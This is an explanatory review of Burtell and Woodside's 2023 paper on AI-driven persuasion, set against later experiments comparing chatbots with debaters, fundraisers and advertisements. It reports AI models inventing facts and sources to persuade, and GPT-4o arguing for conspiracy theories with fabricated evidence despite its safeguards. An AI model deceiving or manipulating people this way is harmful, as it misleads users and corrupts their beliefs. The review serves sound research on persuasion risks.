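# Matthew Burtell's 2023 analysis of AI persuasion, compared with later evidence

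## What "Artificial Influence" claimed in 2023

"Artificial Influence: An Analysis Of AI-Driven Persuasion" is a March 2023 paper by Matthew Burtell and Thomas Woodside, two students at Yale University, on how AI systems might change people's beliefs and what societies could do about it. Until recently, humans had done nearly all the persuading in advertising, politics, medicine and ordinary conversation, and Burtell and Woodside asked what happens when machines do some of it. The paper came out the week OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, less than four months after ChatGPT brought chatbots to a mass audience. Burtell and Woodside ran no experiments and based their arguments on the properties of the technology, news events and earlier research, including work on recommender systems, the software that picks what a person sees next on a site like YouTube.

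Burtell served in the US Navy before studying computer science and mathematics at Yale. After graduating in 2023, he joined the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. In 2025 he advised Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI and competition policy as a fellow of TechCongress, a programme that places technologists in Congress, and he has since become a senior policy analyst at the America First Policy Institute. He and Woodside contributed equally to the analysis. Woodside had worked on machine learning safety at Berkeley and the Center for AI Safety, and he also went on to CSET.

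### A definition without intent

Burtell and Woodside define AI persuasion as "a process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of ...". This is broader than the everyday meaning of persuasion, which implies an intent to change someone's mind. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who in 2022 talked at length with LaMDA, a conversational language model the company was developing, and became convinced that it had feelings. Nobody had built LaMDA to convince people of this, and it is doubtful whether a language model of that kind could intend anything, so a definition that required intent would exclude his case.

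There is also a practical argument for counting only changes of belief, because doing so avoids the question of what the system intended. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which appeared the same month, kept intent as one of four dimensions of manipulation, alongside incentives, covertness and harm. It defines a system as having intent if the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This is hard to check. The formal tests the paper reviews depend, for instance, on whether the system foresaw the result and whether the result served its goals, but a language model's goals and picture of the world cannot be inspected. A model can also learn manipulative behaviour that no designer wanted, either by imitating human text that contains it or because training rewards whatever earns approval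 and clicks.

This definition is broad. It counts a chatbot that corrects a user's mistake about the boiling point of water as persuading, just as much as one that talks a pensioner into a fraud. Carroll and Chan's other dimensions, covertness and harm, distinguish such cases, and *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) therefore sets the definition beside separate ones for manipulation and deception. In one respect, the definition is narrower than the examples in "Artificial Influence". It concerns beliefs, while the paper's abstract opens with actions such as buying products, watching videos and clicking on search results.

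The paper's main example of a machine with which people form lasting relationships is Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that Microsoft launched in China in 2014. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, reported that conversations with it averaged 23 turns per session, compared with 9 for conversations between humans in their own user study. Burtell and Woodside expected more such humanlike systems, and expected ongoing relationships to make them more persuasive. The Xiaoice figure supports only the first expectation, because it measures how long people keep talking, which the Microsoft team had optimised Xiaoice to increase, and not whether their opinions change.

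### The claims

The paper ranges widely, but its argument comes down to six claims that later evidence can bear on.

1. AI systems may persuade better than people do. A system can draft many candidate replies and send whichever it predicts will work best, which Burtell and Woodside compare to having a team of speechwriters. It does not tire, lose patience or worry about its reputation. Talking to people costs it little, so a system that urges a patient to exercise can check in as often as helps, where a doctor might wait months between visits. It can also play a role, such as that of a mental health professional, and gain the confidence that people place in the role.

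2. Other features may hold AI back. It has no body, and so no body language and no first-hand experience (a language model's restaurant review comes from something that has never eaten). Many people distrust new technology, although Burtell and Woodside concede that some may trust a machine more than a person. Humans also shift their views to match those around them, and whether this pressure to conform works in a private chat with a machine was, they wrote, an open question.

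3. Personalisation at scale would be a "dramatic force multiplier". Tailoring an argument to one listener takes a human persuader time and knowledge of that listener. Software could do it for millions at once.

4. Persuasive power would shift towards those with the expertise, money and data to build and run such systems.

5. Opinion could change en masse and quickly. Machines could produce elaborate stories to explain away any inconsistency, so that how far a belief spreads would depend less on whether it is true.

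6. Humans could lose some control over their own future. If most of a society's persuasive power sat in machines, people's beliefs would come to track what the machines put out. Those beliefs would then depend on the few people who run the systems, or on whatever the systems' incentives happen to favour, such as making people more predictable and profitable as consumers.

Burtell and Woodside then considered possible remedies and concluded that none would fully solve the problem. They argue that prohibition fails because almost anything can persuade. As an example, they note that the Thai government supports Thai restaurants abroad in the hope of improving opinions of Thailand. A ban wide enough to cover every means of persuasion would outlaw a large part of AI, a narrower one would leave loopholes, and a national one would do little about foreign systems. Labelling AI output helps less than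 it seems to, since people may find an argument convincing even when they know a machine wrote it.

"Artificial Influence" expressed more hope for truthful AI, meaning systems that developers train, and outsiders check, to avoid falsehood. In the feasible version, the system avoids stating things that it could have recognised as probably false. The paper preferred a stricter version that also forbids misleading people with true statements, but nobody knew how to build it. The paper also doubted that laws written for human persuaders would work for AI. The US Federal Trade Commission does not evaluate "puffery" such as "this is the best product ever", presumably because customers discount it in an advertisement. They may not discount it when it comes from an assistant they trust. A problem for all of these measures is that once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up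 the trained model), or a thief steals them, anyone with enough computing power can run the model without restrictions.

Some of Burtell and Woodside's claims are predictions that events can prove wrong. They wrote that AI persuasion was likely to increase, that both well-meaning and malevolent actors "will" use it, and that persuasive power will move towards opaque systems if nobody intervenes. Their description of personalisation as a dramatic force multiplier predicts the size of the effect as well as its direction, so evidence of a very small effect would contradict it. They also predicted that remedies would not be airtight, which is a safe prediction because few laws on any subject are.

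The rest of the paper's claims are about possibilities. It lists reasons for and against AI being more persuasive than people, without predicting which side will prove right. Burtell and Woodside write that rapid mass change and loss of control "could" happen. One of their gravest warnings is of serious damage to public discourse if systems that are, for instance, more persuasive than 99% of humans spread without regulation. No single experiment can refute a claim that something could happen, but evidence on whether the steps leading to it hold can make it more or less plausible. Burtell and Woodside should not be faulted because a catastrophe has not happened, or credited with foreseeing something they only listed as possible.

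### How later researchers measure persuasion

Persuasion under this definition can be tested by asking people what they believe before and after an AI system argues with them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, did this with almost 77,000 adults in Britain, who rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten turns. Asking twice is not enough by itself, because people's answers can also change because they have second thoughts, click carelessly, or guess what the researchers hope to see. Researchers therefore also need a control group that receives no persuasion on the issue, and they need to assign people to groups at random so that the groups are alike on average at the start. In later experiments that compared AI with human persuaders, Hackenburg, Wagner and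 colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had the control group chat with ChatGPT on a neutral topic, so that everyone had a conversation and only its content differed.

Suppose 3,000 people rate the statement "The city should close its centre to cars", and a computer randomly assigns 1,000 of them to each of three conversations.

| Conversation | Average before | Average after | Persuasive effect |
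|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk about cooking (control) | 40 | 42 | none, by definition |
| Human argues for closure | 40 | 48 | 48 − 42 = 6 points |
| AI argues for closure | 40 | 52 | 52 − 42 = 10 points |

The AI group moved by 12 points, but the control group moved by 2 without any persuasion, so the AI system's effect was 10 points. Researchers call these percentage points because the scale runs to 100. They describe average movement along the scale, so an effect of 10 points does not mean that a tenth of the participants switched sides. Everyone may have moved by 10, or a fifth of them by 50 while the rest did not move.

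In the example, the AI system beats the human by 4 points. Another 3,000 people would give a slightly different figure, and a confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 points, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 1,000 is √(20²/1000 + 20²/1000), or about 0.9 points. The 95% confidence interval extends roughly twice that far on either side of the estimate, from 2.2 to 5.8 points. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that if researchers computed such intervals repeatedly in sound studies, 95% of them would contain the true value. Since this interval excludes zero, researchers would call the difference statistically significant.

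If the same study had 50 people in each group and the averages came out the same, the AI system would still lead by 4 points, but the standard error would grow to 4 and the interval would run from −3.8 to 11.8. Because that interval includes zero, the difference would no longer be significant. The data would fit a tie, a small human lead, or an AI lead of almost 12 points, which would be larger than the whole effect of the AI conversation, so they wouldn't show that AI and humans are equally persuasive. Greenland and colleagues give the general rule that a non-significant result means only that zero is one of many values compatible with the data. Even a well-planned study can miss real differences. In the worked case in *Making 'null effects' informative*, the researchers have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of a given size, so they will miss a true effect of that size one time in ten.

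This matters for Burtell and Woodside's first claim because early comparisons often found no significant difference. For *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic had people rate claims from 1 to 7 before and after reading a short written argument. The human-written arguments scored highest. Those from Claude 3 Opus, then the company's most capable model, scored slightly lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. Anthropic summarised the result as "roughly as persuasive as humans". That may well have been true, but the significance test does not establish it. The control was also weaker than in the later British experiments. Its participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their stable answers show little about how much opinions on an unsettled policy question drift on their own.

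To show that two persuaders are about equal, a study needs an interval narrow enough to exclude any difference that would matter. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to human typing speed and message length and found a difference of 0.0 points between it and trained debaters, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. This is good evidence of a tie, because any real gap is probably under two points. When they compared AI with professional fundraisers on donations some months after the conversation, the difference was 1.4 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0. That difference isn't significant either, but the interval is too wide for the result to be good evidence of a tie.

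## Whether AI out-persuades people, and why

The evidence on Burtell and Woodside's first claim changed a great deal between 2024 and 2026. Early experiments found AI about as persuasive as ordinary people. By 2026, AI was more persuasive than championship debaters in text conversations, mainly because it can present far more information in a few minutes than a person can type.

### From rough parity to a clear lead

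Anthropic's 2024 comparison, in which Claude 3 Opus scored slightly below human writers, is now mostly of historical interest. Anthropic chose 28 topics on which it expected people not to hold firm opinions, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote two opposing claims for each, 56 in all. Three people each wrote about 250 words in support of each claim, with a bonus for the most persuasive author, and each model wrote arguments of the same length using four prompts. The study had 3,832 participants. Most readers kept their rating of the claim or raised it by one point on the seven-point scale.

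Newer models scored higher than older ones of the same class. The most persuasive of the four prompts allowed the model to make up facts and sources. Anthropic acknowledged that it had tested only single messages, so the writer could not answer a reader's objections, and that its human writers were not experts in persuasion. The single-message format probably made the AI less persuasive than it could have been, and the humans probably scored lower than experts would have, so a better test could have put either side clearly ahead instead of nearly tied.

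A year later, the evidence still showed no clear average difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared the two directly, with 17,422 participants in total. AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, a tiny difference that was not statistically significant. But about three quarters of the variation in results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. AI did better than people in some settings and worse in others, and the analysis had only twelve estimates, too few to establish which features of a setting mattered.

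That average is also a poor guide to newer models. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025. Five of their twelve estimates came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven concerned single messages, although AI is more persuasive in conversation. In the 2025 experiments on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o changed people's views 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model.

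### AI against debaters and fundraisers

In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against people with a proven talent for persuasion. In four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations, each with an AI system or a human, without being told which. Three of the experiments concerned ten British policy questions, and these conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems were commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to argue from facts and evidence.

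Their opponents included 132 ordinary members of an online survey panel and the 87 top finishers in a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another 56 were debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. The debaters chose the policy questions, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The last group was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations.

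| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead over them (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

None of these intervals is close to zero. Among people who had opposed the stance at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the human group. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately, in case a few individuals were far more persuasive than the average. The best debater's effect was 9.9 points, four points below the AI average.

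The researchers then tried to help 43 of the debaters catch up by giving them eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI, read its prompt, see how far each of their past conversations had shifted the other person's views, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. The gap between the debaters and the AI narrowed from 6.0 to 4.1 points when each group is compared with the AI in its own experiment.

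The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after chatting with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had already raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. This is good evidence that AI's advantage extends beyond survey answers, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than signing up for a monthly payment or changing one's vote.

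The experiments also matched strangers with strangers. Much persuasion happens between people who know each other, and these experiments don't show that AI would persuade someone better than a friend or family doctor would. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might also be more persuasive than the groups they tested.

### AI against campaign advertisements

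Political campaigns rarely get 14 minutes of a voter's attention, and much of their persuasion is done through advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared the two in experiments with 19,145 participants in total. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower in-state college fees, a chat with AI raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points over a control group, while a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. (These points count people who end up on one side, so they are not comparable with movement along a 100-point scale.)

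For a second issue, the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the video advertisement with a blank page. Chen and colleagues therefore took the advertisement's effect from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the samples. The resulting estimate was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for AI. This comparison is weaker because the two groups were not in the same experiment.

Even the immigration result doesn't show that AI argues better than the people who make advertisements, because the chat format may explain the difference. The chatbots typically wrote over 600 words and responded to what each participant said, whereas a speaker in a short video says perhaps 150 words a minute and can't respond to viewers. A campaign deciding how to spend its money may not care why the chat works better. Researchers who want to separate the quality of the argument from the format would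 need to compare AI with a human in the same chat window, as the 2026 British experiments did.

### Choosing among candidate replies

For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues built the automated team of speechwriters that Burtell and Woodside had imagined.

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o tried to persuade someone, together with the person's change of opinion.
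2. They used these to train another copy of GPT-4o as a reward model, which predicts from the conversation so far how persuasive a reply will be.
3. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted 12 possible replies at every turn, or 20 in the last experiment.
4. The reward model scored the drafts, and the system sent the one with the highest score.

This method raised the persuasive effect of two open models from Meta by 2.3 points, from a starting level of 7.3. The smaller model, a version of Llama that can run on a good laptop, went from about 6 points to 9. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, that made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive model. Training the Llama models just to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations produced no significant gain.

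Selection therefore works, but it helps the strongest models much less. Across GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, it added an average of 0.6 points to an effect of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the drafts of a heavily trained commercial model resemble one another, which leaves the reward model little to choose between. The reward model also chose only among drafts written from the same prompt, and a wider choice might have added more. AI does not need this technique to out-persuade people, since the systems that defeated the debaters in 2026 were commercial models working from a prompt.

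Other changes to the models mattered more than scale. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size but with different post-training by OpenAI, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers' trend line predicts a gain of about 3.2 points from using 100 times as much computing power for initial training. A prompt that told the model to supply facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than a prompt that only told it to be as persuasive as possible. Personalisation added less than half a point.

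Hackenburg and colleagues report 76,977 participants, but that figure is the sum of three experiments, and many people took part in more than one. According to the paper's supplement, the number of different people was 42,357. This is still a very large sample for this kind of research, and random assignment makes the comparisons fair.

### Stamina and speed

Tirelessness explains little of AI's lead in these experiments. Fatigue should have made human persuaders less effective over a series of conversations, but Hackenburg and colleagues found no such decline. They also tested a version of the AI held to the debaters' pace. Its conversations averaged 6.4 turns, about as many as the unrestricted AI's and more than the coached debaters' 4.7, but it only tied with the debaters in persuasiveness.

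Burtell and Woodside also considered check-ins repeated over months, but the 2026 study cannot test their effect because it used a 14-minute chat. It also cannot test whether people trust a machine more when it plays a professional role, because participants did not know whether they were talking to a machine.

Most of the AI's lead comes from writing more and faster. The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about 55 words and made it wait 92 seconds, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Because they assigned people at random to the slow or the fast version, this is strong evidence that volume and speed cause the advantage. The gap between the AI and human typists may be somewhat larger in the experiment than in ordinary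 life, because the chat software stopped the human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for an answer.

Throughput is not among the strengths that Burtell and Woodside listed, although their warning about how quickly machines could produce elaborate stories came close.

The reason volume persuades is less certain. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the extra words matter because they contain more factual claims. The fast AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slow one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Participants who talked to the slow AI also gave much lower ratings for the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned. Ratings for how well understood they felt dropped only about half as much.

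However, the number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness. The debaters' gain of 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies that they made only four or five per conversation after coaching. The slow AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive, so the debaters seem to have persuaded more with each claim. The experiment also changed length, delay and number of claims together. A longer reply has room for examples and answers to objections, and a person who reads 294 words every few moments has less time to think of a rebuttal.

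Another reason for caution is that the instruction to use facts and evidence, which had worked best in the *Science* study, made no difference on average when Chen and colleagues gave it to their models. In their second experiment, it raised the effects of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 by about three points each, which is small relative to the standard errors. It lowered GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 points, and had also lowered GPT-4.1's effect in the first experiment. Chen and colleagues then had an AI model rate the conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Explicit sources and numbers had almost no association with changes of opinion, while suggestions to act, such as signing a petition, had the strongest.

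The causation in that association may be reversed, because a chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who is already being persuaded. The prompt result is more reliable because Chen and colleagues assigned the prompts at random, although they covered only two American issues. It means that telling a model to cite facts does not reliably make it persuasive. It does not undermine the finding on throughput, which came from slowing and shortening the AI's replies.

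### The cost to accuracy

If AI persuades by making many claims, it matters whether those claims are true. For the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Prompting the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. Selecting replies with the reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by about two percentage points. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

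This does not show that falsehoods persuade better than truths. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that helped run the study, offers a plausible explanation in *How do AI models persuade?*: a model that has to keep producing facts may run out of reliable ones and resort to weaker material. The success of the prompt that allowed invention in Anthropic's study seems to suggest that falsehoods help, but that prompt also asked for facts, statistics and sources, so it may have worked because the arguments were specific rather than because they were false.

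Burtell and Woodside worried that AI systems would have an incentive to produce plausible falsehoods whenever users were unlikely to notice. Users did fail to notice in the 2026 experiments, where Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that it had lied or made things up. But the incentive looks weaker than Burtell and Woodside feared, because inaccurate claims did not make the AI more persuasive and were more like a by-product of how much it said.

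This has mixed implications for truthful AI. A rule against stating probable falsehoods might barely reduce an AI's persuasiveness, since training on successful conversations made the Llama models' claims about five percentage points more accurate without making them less persuasive. The automated checking in the *Science* study also resembles Burtell and Woodside's proposal that AI systems could check one another's statements after the fact. But a truthful system could remain very persuasive by overwhelming someone with accurate facts that all favour one side, which only the stricter version of truthful AI would forbid.

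### Voice and the missing body

Burtell and Woodside expected people to trust AI less because it has no body. The text experiments don't test this, because a chat window also hides the human persuader's face and voice. AI was more persuasive, but in a medium where people can't use some of their natural advantages.

Experiments with spoken AI have begun to fill part of the gap, and one shows that a synthetic voice without a body can change minds, even on a divisive subject. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain to rate whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most of them then talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. The researchers told the model to hold one position or the other, but not to try to persuade anyone. Opinions moved towards whichever position the model held,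 and moved further when it held that feminism had not gone far enough. Opinions also moved towards "not far enough" when the model had no assigned position.

But Frantzi and colleagues did not include a text chat or a human speaker, so their experiment cannot show whether voice makes AI more persuasive or whether a person would have done better. Speech might even reduce AI's main advantage, since listening to 294 words takes longer than a chatbot takes to display them. Being seen may help human persuaders only modestly. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than the same kind of message in text. They leave open how AI would perform in a courtroom or a negotiation, where a persuader's standing and rapport with the audience may matter more.

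## Personal data, trust and lasting belief change

Burtell and Woodside wrote that persuasion "is most effective when it is personal". Their evidence was a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, in which 76% of customers said that unpersonalised recommendations frustrated them, and 78% said they were more likely to buy again from companies that personalised their recommendations. The survey measured shoppers' preferences, not whether a tailored argument changes more minds than a generic one. Researchers have since made that comparison several times, and most have found a small benefit or none they could detect.

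Besides knowing someone's age and politics, a persuader can respond to the reasons that person gives for a belief, or draw on trust built over months. Conversations that address people's own reasons have produced large and lasting changes in belief, but there is little evidence on how much a long relationship adds to persuasion.

### Tailoring to demographic data

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either another participant or GPT-4 for ten minutes, with randomly assigned sides. In half of the conditions, the opponent saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and GPT-4 was told to use this information to argue more convincingly. Participants rated their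 agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. A 2024 working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, had reported almost the same results from the first 820 participants.

| Opponent | Odds of greater agreement with the opponent, compared with a human who had no personal data (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | 81.2% higher (26.0% to 160.7% higher) |
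| GPT-4 without personal data | 21.9% higher (16.2% lower to 77.3% higher) |
| Human with personal data | 15.7% lower (42.2% lower to 23.0% higher) |

The 81.2% figure is easy to misread because it describes odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If two persuaders are equally good, the odds that one beats the other are 1 to 1. Odds 81.2% higher are 1.812 to 1, a probability of 1.812 / (1.812 + 1), or 64.4%. Suppose we compare someone who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal data and someone who debated a human. GPT-4 would be the more persuasive opponent in 64.4% of such pairs, excluding ties.

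The 81% figure does not mean that GPT-4 moved opinions 1.81 times as far. In a simpler analysis, Salvi and colleagues estimated that people moved 0.36 points further on the five-point scale when they debated a GPT-4 that had their personal data than when they debated a human. Gizmodo's *AI Gets Really Good at Debating When It Knows Who You Are* reported that the AI was "64.4% more persuasive", but 64.4% is how often it won, and a debater can win that often by small margins.

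Comparing GPT-4 directly with and without personal data gives odds that are 48.7% higher with the data, with an interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. The results are therefore consistent with no benefit or a very large one. The original article called this difference statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) fixed a calculation error and withdrew the claim in *Author Correction*. The table shows that GPT-4 significantly outperformed humans only when it had the data, but this doesn't establish that the data made the difference. One result can be significant and another not even if the gap between them is due to chance, and the table's first two intervals overlap a great deal.

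The format may also have made GPT-4 look weaker than it was. The researchers told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it could not use the large volume of text that later gave AI its lead over expert debaters.

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no benefit from tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts inserted people's own demographic and political details into GPT-4's instructions and had it write 200-word messages on four political issues. The tailored messages had an average effect of 4.8 points, compared with 6.2 for a generic message, but the difference was not statistically significant. On sanctions against China, the tailored messages were significantly worse, at 7.3 points against 11.9. Giving the model more details about a person made no significant difference.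 Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have reduced groups to stereotypes, which could put readers off.

Teeny and Matz replied to Hackenburg and Margetts that demographic details are too crude and that richer psychological information would work better. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found some support for this in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*. They used ChatGPT to rewrite political advertisements to suit readers' personalities, and these were slightly more persuasive than generic ones. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that one null result does not prove that personalisation can't work. But they pointed out that political campaigns can get demographic data far more easily than psychological profiles. They added that their experiment had measured attitude change directly, unlike some of the studies Teeny and Matz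 cited. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that microtargeted messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

The most precise estimate comes from the 2025 *Science* study, in which Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of personalisation. They put personal information in the prompt, trained models on personalised conversations, and used a reward model that accounted for the information. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than one point. Personalisation therefore multiplied the effect by about 1.05, which is far from Burtell and Woodside's "dramatic force multiplier". A campaign that reaches millions of people might still want the extra half point, because software can tailor messages at almost no extra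 cost.

### Answering a person's own reasons

Some models in the *Science* study saw a participant's written explanation of their opinion before the conversation began, but this also did little to increase persuasion. Every model, including those without personal data, could still respond to what people typed during the conversation. The comparison therefore measures the value of knowing someone's reasons in advance and provides little evidence about the value of answering them.

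In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested conversations tailored to each person's reasons for believing a conspiracy theory. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and two people may believe the same theory because of different evidence, so a general rebuttal can miss what convinced them. Participants described a theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarized the description in a short statement, which they rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model then used their explanation to argue against the theory over three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the AI about an unrelated topic, and participants in both groups knew they were talking to an AI.

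In the first of two main experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group, who argued with the AI, than in the control group. In the second, it fell by 12.3 points more. These are falls of about 20% from people's starting levels, such as from 80 to 64. After the first experiment, 27% of the treatment group no longer leaned towards believing the theory, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who considered the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

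The researchers recontacted participants from the first experiment after two months. Average belief had changed by 0.03 points since the end of the conversation, with an interval from −2.2 to 2.3. This is good evidence that almost all of the effect lasted, because the interval is narrow compared with the effect of 16.8 points. Some participants did not return, but the effect would still be 12.7 points if all of them had gone back to their original beliefs.

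Changes in political opinion seem to fade more. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. One possible reason is that people keep hearing arguments from both sides of a policy question, while someone who has learned that a piece of evidence was false may have no reason to believe it again.

These figures for conspiracy beliefs come from the original article, and *Science* published an expression of concern about it in June 2026. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026, which cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190 and still show a fall in belief of about 20% that lasts for two months. The political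 scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the main finding in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

The study did not include human persuaders, so it can't show that AI is better at this than a patient, well-informed person. It also didn't compare conversations that answered people's own evidence with equally long ones that ignored it. Later experiments narrow down the explanation somewhat. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, and the effect persisted under most of the changes. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. An AI that answered their particular claims reduced their confidence in those claims more than a plain statement that the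 claims were wrong did. Arguments fitted to people's values did not differ significantly in effect from arguments fitted to the information they had given.

The method also works on beliefs tied to prejudice. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, from ADL, an organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, describes an experiment with 1,224 American adults. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced belief in these theories, and people who had started with unfavourable views of Jews came to see them more favourably. The method can also work on new theories, before people become attached to them. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested it on 789 people in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, also reports that chatbots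 can counter conspiracy theories while they are still emerging.

### Strengthening false beliefs

The same kind of conversation can make people believe a conspiracy theory. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the AI argued either for or against it. Three of the experiments used versions of GPT-4o.

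| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when it argued against the theory (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard, with an instruction to argue truthfully | 4.6 | 11.0 |

These are changes from before the conversation to after it. The researchers did not use a control group, because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change in people who discussed something else.

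The standard model argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to, so OpenAI's safeguards gave almost no protection. One participant began 49% confident that the government was spreading chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and was 99% confident after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. A second conversation, in which the AI corrected its false claims, reduced this to 10%.

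The instruction to argue truthfully reduced the share of clearly false claims in arguments for conspiracy theories from 23% to 6%, and the arguments' persuasive effect by about two thirds. This complicates the *Science* study's finding that fabricated information did not make a model more persuasive on political issues. A policy question usually has plenty of accurate evidence on both sides, so a persuader gains little by inventing more. Fact-checking rated 91% of the conspiracy theories as false, and someone arguing for a false theory has much less accurate evidence to use.

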